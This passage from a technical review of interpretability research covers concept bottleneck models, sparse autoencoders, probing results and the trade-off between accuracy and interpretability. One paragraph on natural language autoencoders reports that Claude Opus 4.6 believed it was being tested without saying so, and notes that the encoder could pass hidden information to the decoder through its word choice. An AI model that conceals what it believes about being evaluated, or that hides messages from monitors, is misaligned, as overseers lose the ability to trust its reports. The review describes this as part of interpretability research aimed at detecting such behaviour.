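I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

*Localisation* requires that a concept affect the label only through the part that a correction changes. Otherwise, the correction would leave a copy of the wrong answer elsewhere, like the extra unit for black beaks in the cuckoo example.

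Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that measures the label error when every concept is set to its true value. This pushes the final layer to use corrected values and the remainders to supply what those values lack. He tested the loss on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts, using a hybrid model with 500 unnamed units. The hybrid was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck model. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid improved more when concepts were corrected. Without the added loss, large hybrids had hardly responded to corrections.

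He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two final layers. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two bottleneck models trained from different random starts. Without the added loss, only 2.0 matched. He concludes that if the bottleneck model counts as interpretable, so should the hybrid.

That conclusion is too strong, because the five largest weights can all belong to named concepts while the 500 unnamed units together determine the answer. If five concepts each contribute 1 to a species' score and each unnamed unit contributes 0.1, the concepts add 5 and the unnamed units add 50. The hybrid's lead of almost 26 points must come from those units. The argument for accuracy is much more convincing, and Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign. They ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before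 crediting it to the concepts.

### Corrections that do harm along the way

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, reported that his two conditions are not enough. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* proves that correcting a concept can increase the expected error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. The final layer learns from the combinations of concept scores and unnamed units that the network usually produces, including its typical mistakes. A correction changes the scores but not the unnamed units, and the final layer may handle the new combination badly.

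Training with every concept corrected doesn't solve this, because people rarely correct every concept. Suppose a model recognises a species when its scores for "red wing" and "red tail" add up to more than 0.5. A bird of this species has a red wing and a brown tail, but the model scores the wing 0 and the tail 1. The sum is 1, so the model gets the species right. If someone corrects only the tail, the sum falls to 0 and the answer becomes wrong. Correcting the wing as well makes it right again.

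Verghese and colleagues looked for such cases with 80 different lists of 50 CUB concepts. They trained hybrid models on each list, corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, and tracked the average label error. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Corrections tended to do more harm with lists that left out more of what distinguishes the species.

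They therefore added another loss, which compares the error before and after one more correction:

average of max(0, error after − error before).

The loss is zero when a correction helps or makes no difference. The training procedure samples corrections at random from every stage, from the first concept to the last. With both losses, the share of harmful correction orders fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in error fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%, although the concept scores were slightly less accurate than in models trained with neither loss.

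The 91.2% figure sounds worse than it is because an order counts as harmful if the average error rises even slightly above its starting value at any of 50 stages, and the increases were small. People also don't choose concepts at random. A birdwatcher might start with the most visible mistakes or the most distinctive features, and Verghese and colleagues leave the effect of such choices to future work.

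## Dictionaries of concepts extracted from activations

A concept list written in advance usually leaves out something the task needs, and much of the leakage in concept models comes from the model compensating for what is missing. Researchers can instead take the list from the network itself. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation vector with a few of them. In image models, dictionary entries are often easier to recognise than single units. In the largest tests, which used language models, classifiers built on dictionary entries were no more accurate than those built on raw activations, and dictionaries of random directions came close to trained ones on several measures.

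### How two units can hold three concepts

A layer with 512 units has too few to give each of 600 concepts its own unit, but it can still represent all 600 if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap a little. This is called *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies it in networks small enough to examine completely.

The smallest interesting case has two units and three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose stripes have the direction (1, 0), a wheel has (−0.5, 0.87) and sky has (−0.5, −0.87). An image's activations are the sum of the directions of the concepts it shows. To read off a concept, a later layer can use that concept's direction as its weights.

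| The image shows | Activations | Reading for stripes | Wheel | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the list | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stripes and a wheel | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 readings are interference, which arises because the directions aren't at right angles. When only one concept is present, setting negative readings to zero removes the interference. When two are present, the network still detects the right two, but at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the readings are the same as for an image with none of them.

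How much this matters depends on how often concepts appear together. If three concepts each appear independently in 1% of images, two or more appear together in about 3 images out of 10,000, so storing the third concept does almost no harm. If each appears independently in half of all images, two or more appear together in half of them.

No rotation can give each of these three concepts its own unit. However, a linear probe that predicts "stripes" whenever the first unit exceeds 0.25 is right for seven of the eight possible combinations of concepts and fails only when all three are present. Superposition can therefore make single units uninterpretable while barely reducing the accuracy of a probe on the raw activations.

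### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer does store concepts this way, listing them requires more entries than the layer has units. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the activation vector v into a longer vector h with one number per dictionary entry, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild v from h:

h = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub><sup>T</sup>(v − b)), v̂ = W<sub>dec</sub><sup>T</sup>h + b.

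ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b is a learned offset. Each row of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one entry. Training needs no labels and minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> |h<sub>j</sub>|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity so that only a few entries are active for any one image. A common alternative to this penalty is the top-k rule, which keeps the K largest values of h and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active entries directly.

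In the example above, a dictionary with the three concept directions turns (1, 0) into h = (1, 0, 0) and rebuilds it exactly. But suppose many images show stripes and a wheel together, and the dictionary has room for a fourth entry. The sum of those two directions, (0.5, 0.87), also has length 1, so a single entry for the combination can rebuild such an image with an activation of 1. Separate entries would need an activation of 1 each, doubling the penalty. Because the loss favours short descriptions, the dictionary may learn one entry for "striped wheel" where a person would use two concepts.

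### Naming the entries

The directions in a finished dictionary still need names. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao et al., 2024) trained an autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors, then searched CLIP's vectors for many words and named each entry after the word closest to its decoder direction. This method is quick, but it works only with CLIP, and the closest word may describe something that no photograph can show.

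De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, to name the dictionary entries. For each entry, they gave it ten images that strongly activated the entry, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that didn't activate it. Half of the second group were random and half closely resembled the first group, which helps rule out names that are too broad. Naming took 10 to 20 seconds and cost about two cents per entry. Some names were wrong. For example, a few names for mole concepts mentioned skin tone, probably because the highlighting had drawn attention to the skin around the mole.

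The researchers removed dictionary entries that never or rarely fired, named the rest, and then merged entries whose names meant nearly the same thing. For ImageNet, this reduced 8,192 entries to 2,648 concepts. They found no single training recipe that worked for every dataset, and they judged whether a dictionary was good enough partly by looking at images.

### Are the entries clearer than units?

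In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on several layers of CLIP and compared their entries with CLIP's own units. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate network, DINOv2, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations. Suppose two parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to a photograph of a ruler. An entry that fires equally on the two parrots and not on the ruler scores 0.9, while one that fires equally on all three scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.37.

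The table shows the score of the best unit or entry at CLIP's last layer. Matryoshka autoencoders must also rebuild the activations from smaller, nested parts of the dictionary.

| | Best score |
|---|---|
| CLIP's own units | 0.01 |
| Top-k dictionary, as many entries as units | 0.57 |
| Matryoshka dictionary, as many entries as units | 0.82 |
| Either type, 64 times as many entries | 1.00 |

Even when the dictionary was no larger than the layer, about 90% of its entries scored higher than the original units, so the improvement doesn't depend on having more entries than the layer has units. However, the highest and lowest scores in the table can be misleading. The score first rescales each unit so that its lowest activation becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A dictionary entry is at 0 for most images, which then drop out of the average. CLIP's units take both positive and negative values,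 so an ordinary image falls near the middle of the range and still counts. A CLIP unit could therefore score close to 0 even if the images that activated it most strongly all showed parrots. A dictionary entry that fires on only two near-identical photographs would score close to 1 without representing a useful concept.

Pach and colleagues also checked the score against people's judgement. In 1,000 questions, 71 participants saw two sets of 16 top images and chose the one that seemed more focused on a single thing. The majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores were almost equal and 93.5% when they were furthest apart. This supports the score as a measure of how alike the top images look, but the test didn't directly compare dictionary entries with units. The study of 481 participants by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, described in the first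 section, did, and it also favoured dictionary directions.

Another experiment tested whether the entries affect what a model does. Pach and colleagues attached a dictionary to the CLIP image encoder in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised the activation of an entry for pencils, the poem became about pencils. They then changed 1,000 entries one at a time, asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word, and measured how well the word fitted the entry's top images. The average fit rose from 0.212 to 0.259, compared with 0.185 for random class names and 0.283 for correct ones. Changing an entry therefore tends to push the model's answers towards what the entry's top images show, an effect that the top images alone could not show.

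Dictionaries with clearer entries reconstruct activations less accurately. The dictionary explained 31.3% of the variance in CLIP's activations with one active entry per image, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. The unexplained variance may contain details that a classifier needs.

### Random dictionaries do surprisingly well

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having found the right concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of those features.

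In tests on language models, the same work compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights. One test, sparse probing, measures how well a classifier can recognise a property of a text from a few dictionary entries. With five entries, the partly random versions were only 3% to 8% behind the fully trained ones. A third version, which could adjust its random decoder directions only slightly, roughly matched fully trained autoencoders of the standard ReLU type at preserving the language model's predictions, and sometimes did better. This resembles the result that concept models can work with random words, because in both cases the trained parts can make good use of directions that nobody chose for their meaning.

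The results also bear on whether two training runs would find the same dictionary. If random directions do almost as well as learned ones, many different dictionaries must score about equally on the usual measures, so those measures can't identify which one the network uses. An entry is more credible if it reappears in runs with different random starting weights, and anyone who plans to base explanations on a dictionary should check this. But reappearing is not enough on its own, because a "striped wheel" entry could reappear every time if the training images favour it.

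### Were the units tangled in the first place?

Nick Cammarata, who helped find the early examples of superposition in image networks, now thinks he and others misread them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he describes retraining InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) with later improvements in network design but the same size and training images. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the new version's units were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that units in small networks cover broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a small network may have a single car unit where a larger one has units for many kinds of car.

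If he is right, researchers could study units directly, without building a dictionary. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it conflicts with some earlier evidence. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the units of ConvNeXt, a much newer design, were slightly harder for people to understand than GoogLeNet's. The findings may differ because the networks include different improvements, or because some people are more generous in judging whether a unit has one meaning.

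Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the positive or negative sides of units in Qwen3-32B have one main function, and his company, Goodfire, has published further evidence. According to a LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of unit activations in one kind of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters also points out that people want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A unit with one clear meaning on ordinary text might respond to something unexpected in those situations.

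### A large accuracy test on language models

The entries could still be useful to a classifier, whatever they represent. When a task depends on only a few of many inputs, a method that favours using few inputs can learn from far fewer examples, as Ng's result in the first section showed. So if a dictionary gives each concept its own entry, a classifier trained on the entries should do better than one trained on raw activations when data are scarce or unreliable.

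Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this prediction on 113 yes-or-no tasks about text, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each text, they took the language model Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) and passed them through existing dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 or one million entries. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 entries whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression with L1 regularisation to those entries.

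The competing methods used raw activations and included logistic regression with a squared penalty, a small neural network and three other standard classifiers. Reporting only the best result would favour whichever side tested more methods. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked a method for each task by its score on validation data, and measured whether test scores improved when dictionary probes were among the options. Where the validation data would be misleading, they compared one dictionary probe with ordinary logistic regression instead.

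| Condition | What varied | Effect of using the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly worse on average, chosen for 14 of 113 tasks |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped at random | No average gain |
| Changed texts | 8 tasks with, for example, translated text | Often worse than logistic regression |

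One of the failures on changed texts can be traced to a single entry that responded to the English phrase "living room" but not at all to its French translation. On English sentences, the entry detected the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. The entry's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it was limited to English.

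Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why an earlier test by Anthropic researchers had slightly favoured dictionaries. That test used one dataset and took each dictionary entry's maximum value across all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks that dictionary probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the raw activations were still limited to the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the competing methods could also combine tokens, using a learned weighting.

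The dictionary entries helped the researchers find problems in two datasets. An entry that responded to ungrammatical text led them to mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. Another, which responded to punctuation, revealed that the machine-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression on raw activations could reveal both problems. The dictionary's practical advantage was that descriptions of its entries were already available.

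Two things may explain why the expected benefit didn't appear. The tasks apparently didn't reduce to one or two clean concepts, since probes did better with more entries and with dictionaries that let more entries respond at once. The dictionary also discards whatever it can't reconstruct, which a probe on the raw activations can still use. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect dictionary might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary linear probes.

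### The response to the negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in people's requests to a language model, including requests unlike those in the training data. Dictionary-based probes did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and took little compute. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. By December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems on which it could measure progress directly.

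Kantamneni and Engels drew a narrower conclusion in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, writing that their results count against current autoencoders but that a future kind might still prove useful. They tested eight designs published over about 15 months, and newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Another group had reported in 2025 that dictionary probes using every entry and every token beat ordinary probes on safety-related text, but the ordinary probes saw only a single token. Anthropic was still developing the method in June 2026, when a post in its *Circuits Updates* called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and proposed a new variant.

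In December 2026, however, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer language models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what they write.

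Natural language autoencoders are an example of this translation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) keeps the basic plan of an autoencoder but replaces the dictionary with a written description. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions became more informative over training, and they helped reveal cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. But nothing in the reward requires the text to be true or readable. The first copy could in principle pass information to the second through its choice of words, much as a concept score can carry information that its name does not express.

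### Image classifiers built on dictionaries

These negative results come from language models and yes-or-no questions about text. In image recognition, researchers mostly use dictionaries to supply the concepts for a bottleneck model, and they aim to lose little accuracy rather than gain any.

SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses CLIP's vectors for a fixed vocabulary of words as its dictionary instead of learning one, so each entry has a name from the start. It approximates an image's vector with a weighted sum of a few of these word vectors. The later method PCBM-ReD works in a similar way, and its average accuracy came within half a point of a linear probe's. A fixed vocabulary may lack a word for a concept that has a direction in CLIP. *Discover-then-Name* avoids this by learning the dictionary before naming its entries, and its classifier uses the entries' activations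 directly as concept scores.

De Santis and colleagues argue that this relies too heavily on the names, since each name is only a guess about what an entry detects. Their method, M-CBM, uses the dictionary only to propose concepts. GPT-4.1 names each concept and then labels whether it appears in up to 1,000 images. M-CBM trains a new detector on those labels, so the detector's score matches the name more closely than the original entry did. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from the detectors' scores.

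The table compares three concept models at an NCC of 5, meaning that about five concepts contribute to each decision. The "original network" is the one M-CBM starts from. Its last layer is a linear classifier on the same activations, so it serves much the same purpose as a linear probe. *Discover-then-Name* uses a CLIP vision transformer instead.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
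| Original network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| *Discover-then-Name* | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |
| *Concepts available to M-CBM* | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| *Concepts available to Discover-then-Name* | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

M-CBM loses 3.0 points of accuracy on birds, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions. *Discover-then-Name* does much worse with so few concepts per decision. Its dictionary describes images in general, and a handful of general concepts may not separate similar birds or lesions. It also starts from a different network with no special training on birds or lesions, so the concepts aren't the only cause of the gap. When De Santis and colleagues averaged accuracy over limits from five to 30 concepts, *Discover-then-Name* reached 69.98% on ImageNet and M-CBM reached 73.64%. Some of *Discover-then-Name*'s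 improvement may be leakage, since random words also do well when more concepts are allowed.

M-CBM's detectors can also learn their concepts better than earlier ones. On birds, they scored a photograph that GPT-4.1 had labelled with a concept higher than one without that label 90% of the time, compared with 62% for VLG-CBM. The figure was 81% for skin lesions, and 67% for the worst tenth of those concepts. Both methods were judged against their own automatic labels, so these figures measure how well the detectors learned the labels, not whether the labels are correct.

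De Santis and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's labels against the human attribute labels for the bird photographs. The two agreed 65.9% of the time when GPT-4.1 was given only the concept's name, and 69.5% when it was also given 25 examples. Showing it one photograph at a time instead of a grid of 25 raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. The human labels are also unreliable, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy is probably higher, but some of M-CBM's detectors must have learned from many wrong labels.

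The explanations are at least short enough to check. In one misdiagnosis, the model scored a lesion as having "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", a sign of basal cell carcinoma, but the lesion was not a basal cell carcinoma. Setting that one score to zero corrected the diagnosis.

The dictionary accounts for only a small loss of accuracy. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the ImageNet network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the network kept 96.6% of its accuracy, losing about 2.6 points. On birds, the figure was 98.4%, a loss of just over one point. M-CBM's detectors read the original activations, so these losses don't directly affect them. Their accuracy depends on whether the chosen concepts separate the classes, how well GPT-4.1 labels them, and how many of them the final layer may use.

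## Why a concept layer can cost accuracy or add it

In most of the comparisons above, concept scores gave accuracy a few points lower than the activations they came from, but in some they did as well or better. Both results are possible in theory. Concept scores can't contain more information about an image than the activations do, so with unlimited data they can at best match the activations' accuracy. With few examples, however, a short list of relevant inputs is easier to learn from. Researchers disagree about how often the loss matters in practice. A concept layer may also change how well a model handles new kinds of data, and how well people make decisions with the model's help.

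### The argument for a cost

Let F be a network's activations for an image, C the scores that a concept layer computes from F, and Y the label. Any classifier that uses C can start from F instead and compute C first, so the best possible classifier on F is at least as accurate as the best one on C. In terms of mutual information, I(C; Y) ≤ I(F; Y).

Suppose an image is equally likely to show a white ambulance, a red fire engine, a polar bear or a brown bear, so identifying its class takes 2 bits of information. A perfect "wheel" detector provides 1 bit by separating the vehicles from the bears. Two equally likely classes remain, so a classifier that uses only this score can't be right more than 50% of the time. Adding a perfect "white" detector provides the other bit by separating the classes within each pair, so the classifier can reach 100%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the chosen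 list of concepts fundamentally limits how far a new model design can ease the trade-off.

*Information Theoretic Feature Transformation Learning for Brain Interfaces* (2019) gives a formula that links missing information to accuracy. In a two-class task, the best classifier's error is at most half of H(Y) − I(C; Y), where H(Y) is the number of bits needed to identify the class and I(C; Y) is the number of those bits the concept scores provide. If the classes are equally likely and the concept scores provide 0.8 of the 1 bit needed, the best classifier on those scores is wrong at most 10% of the time.

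Losing information doesn't always lower accuracy, though. In a collection of wolf and dog photographs, half taken in snow and half on grass, wolves might make up 90% of the snow pictures and 60% of the grass ones. The best guess is then "wolf" for every picture, whether or not the guesser knows the setting, and it will be right 75% of the time. A concept layer lowers accuracy only if it gives the same scores to images that need different answers.

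The inequality also compares the best classifiers of any form, while most studies fit linear ones. If the scores are nonlinear functions of the activations, a linear classifier can be more accurate on the scores than on the activations. A person who corrects a score can also add evidence that F lacks.

### The argument for a gain

With limited data, the best possible classifier matters less than the one that training finds. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, used this distinction to work out when interpretability must reduce accuracy. They left interpretability undefined, assuming only that someone can judge each classifier interpretable or not, and that training must then choose from the interpretable ones.

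A classifier's expected error has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the permitted set. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a worse classifier because it looked best on a limited number of examples. Shrinking the set can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, since fewer classifiers can look good by luck.

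For yes-or-no tasks, with probability 1 − δ, the worst-case estimation error is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/m). Here m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension of the set of classifiers, which is the largest number of examples they can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, d is the number of inputs plus one. Ignoring the log term, the bound for a linear classifier on 2,048 activations is about 3.7 times the bound for one on 150 concepts.

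In the following invented case, the best interpretable classifier is 3 points worse than the best classifier overall, and both estimation errors shrink in proportion to 1/√m.

| Training examples | Error, any classifier allowed | Error, interpretable only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% + 8% = 18% | 13% + 3% = 16% |
| 16,000 | 10% + 2% = 12% | 13% + 0.75% = 13.75% |

The interpretable classifier is more accurate with fewer than about 2,800 examples and less accurate with more. If the interpretable set had contained an equally good classifier, the interpretable classifier would have stayed more accurate, by a margin that shrank towards zero as the number of examples grew.

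A flexible model can also learn faster than this formula suggests. When some unrestricted classifier is almost perfect, the estimation error can fall in proportion to 1/m. An interpretable set that lacks such a classifier may then lose its advantage even when there are few examples.

This analysis fits a concept bank well, because the bank's fixed detectors limit the final classifier to functions of their scores. Any short list of inputs would reduce the estimation error, but a random one would probably raise the approximation error much more. The outside data help in choosing a list that suits the task, as in the one-example test by Ahsan and colleagues. The analysis fits jointly trained bottleneck models less well, because Dziugaite and colleagues assume that what counts as interpretable doesn't depend on the training examples, while the detectors in these models change along with the classifier.

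Learning an interpretable rule can also take more computing time. For example, a rule might answer "yes" if an image meets at least one of three conditions, each of which requires certain concepts to be present or absent. Finding such a rule from examples is infeasible in general, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong. But an efficient method can learn the same rule rewritten as a long list of requirements, each of the form "a or b or c". With 20 concepts, there are 64,000 possible requirements to consider. The list can give exactly the same answers as the original rule, but it is much harder to read.

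### Rudin's case against a general trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units.

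Her theoretical argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, all models whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best. Very different methods often reach similar accuracy on the same data, so for many problems this set is probably large and varied. If so, it probably contains an interpretable model. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) likewise says that the trade-off arises only when no accurate model is interpretable. In that case, one can measure the trade-off by how much accuracy is lost in choosing an interpretable model.

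This is consistent with the formal analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues, who treat problems with simple, accurate models as the case where the added approximation error is small. How common such problems are remains in dispute. The Rashomon argument can't settle that, because it implies only that a large set of accurate models probably contains a readable one.

Rudin supports her view with several applications. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors. A model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and the number of past offences, had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, interpretable models did as well as black boxes.

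She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from using an interpretable model's results to find errors in the data, then reprocessing the data. Almost all the comparisons described so far use a fixed dataset, so they don't measure this benefit.

### From tables to images

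Most of this evidence comes from tables of named variables. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two more examples. In the first, the best black-box method beat the main transparent one by less than 5% in accuracy on average across 16 classification tasks from drug research. The second, a study of real policy problems, found no direct trade-off, but also found that the interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

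A table already lists each person's age and number of past offences. The complex model and the simple one both start from these named values, so comparing the models tests only whether a simple rule can combine the values. With an image, a program must first estimate values such as "striped" from pixels, and the list of concepts may omit something necessary for the task. The evidence from tables therefore supports using a simple final layer on top of concept scores. It provides little information about how much accuracy image models lose when those scores replace activations, which is the step that reduces their accuracy most.

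Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features. For images, she argues that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Her main example is ProtoPNet, but it did much worse than a plain network in some later tests by Wickramanayake and colleagues.

The Rashomon argument has another problem with images. An accurate model can have the form of a concept model but the wrong names for its concepts, so finding a concept model in the Rashomon set doesn't mean that an interpretable one exists. Tapli and colleagues showed that the set includes concept models whose concepts are words from an article on Roman law. In tabular data, by contrast, a short rule about age does depend on age.

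### A measured price: pain in sheep

In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) measured how much accuracy was lost by using a bottleneck to detect pain in sheep. Sheep hide pain, but trained people can recognise it from signs such as partly closed eyes, rotated ears and a tense nose. The dataset has 484 photographs of sheep faces, of which 334 show no pain, 126 moderate pain and 24 severe pain.

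Because a model that always answers "no pain" would be right 69% of the time, the researchers mainly report Cohen's kappa. It equals (a − e)/(1 − e), where a is the observed agreement with the labels and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. Always giving the same answer scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

All the models in the table start from the same type of image network, which encodes each eye, ear and nose separately. The attention model mixes in text vectors for clinical phrases such as "ears rotated backward". The bottleneck model predicts the label using only scores for eight named states.

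| Model | Kappa | Accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder without explanations | 0.609 | 83.1% | – |
| Attention to clinical phrases | 0.578 | 81.4% | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| Bottleneck trained without concept labels | 0.528 | 79.1% | 10.9% |
| Bottleneck with each region scored alone | 0.446 | 77.7% | 91.1% |

The bottleneck's kappa is 0.085 lower than the encoder's and 0.054 lower than the attention model's. Kappa varied by 0.05 to 0.10 across the five splits of the data, so the researchers don't claim that any single difference is significant. The attention model is also a poor choice for anyone who wants explanations. Removing a clinical phrase changed the score of the model's predicted class by about 0.0001, so the phrases it highlighted had practically no effect on its predictions.

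Performance may drop further if each part of the face needs its own explanation. The standard bottleneck model exchanges information between regions before it scores them, so its "eye" score partly depends on the ears. Without this exchange, concept accuracy rises to 91.1%, but kappa is 0.163 below that of the encoder, which doesn't exchange information between regions either.

The model probably loses accuracy because it has too few examples to learn to detect the states, not because concepts are missing. The pain label of each photograph is the highest pain level among its annotated regions, so the true states determine it completely. The most severe nose state, an extended V shape, occurs only once in the dataset. Yet in a sample of 12 test images, the model assigned it to six of 11 noses, all of which people had labelled as relaxed, and counted it as evidence against pain. The model's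 score for this state evidently tracks some other feature that is common in pain-free sheep.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also warn against relying on overall concept accuracy. The bottleneck was right 80.1% of the time, less often than the 86.9% achieved by always guessing the most common state for each region. But that constant guess never detects a sign of pain, while the bottleneck detected 59% of partly closed eyes and 53% of rotated ears. Averaged over the seven states with enough examples, the bottleneck recognised 56.3% of cases, compared with 42.9% for the constant guess.

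The version trained without concept labels agrees with the pain labels equally well, even though its concept scores are nearly always wrong. Other concept models similarly stayed accurate when their concepts were random words.

### When the data change

A model can do well on test images by using clues that don't hold elsewhere. Rudin describes a network for detecting pneumonia that relied on the word "portable", which appears on X-rays from a certain type of machine. A concept layer might prevent such errors by including no concept that could carry the clue.

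Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built a bottleneck model called KnoBo to test this idea. A language model used articles in the medical database PubMed to write 150 questions for each type of image, such as "Is there lung collapse?" The researchers trained the X-ray detectors on 377,110 X-rays from another collection, and a language model read the doctors' reports to decide whether each concept was present. No such reports existed for skin lesions, so they used descriptions written by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. A penalty on the final layer pushes each weight towards the sign that medical knowledge suggests.

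They then created training sets with a misleading clue. For example, all the images with a disease might come from one hospital and all those without it from another. They reversed the association in the test images. The table gives average accuracy over five such datasets for each type of image, and over five datasets without an added clue.

| Model | X-rays: clue holds | Clue reversed | Ordinary data | Skin: clue holds | Clue reversed | Ordinary data |
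|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear probe | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| Probe after training on the concept data | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

When the clue reverses, KnoBo is 28 points more accurate than the linear probe on X-rays and 18 points more accurate on skin lesions. On ordinary data, it is less accurate than the probe, by under a point on X-rays and almost 5 points on skin lesions. Yang and colleagues think the skin lesion detectors were worse because there was no large set of images with reports.

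The third row helps to separate the effect of the concept layer from that of its extra training data. For that model, the researchers trained the backbone on the data used for the concept detectors, then fitted an ordinary linear probe. This accounts for 24 of the 28 points on X-rays, but only 7 of the 18 on skin lesions. Much of the robustness on X-rays therefore seems to come from the extra data, although the model with the concept layer is also 6 points more accurate on ordinary X-rays.

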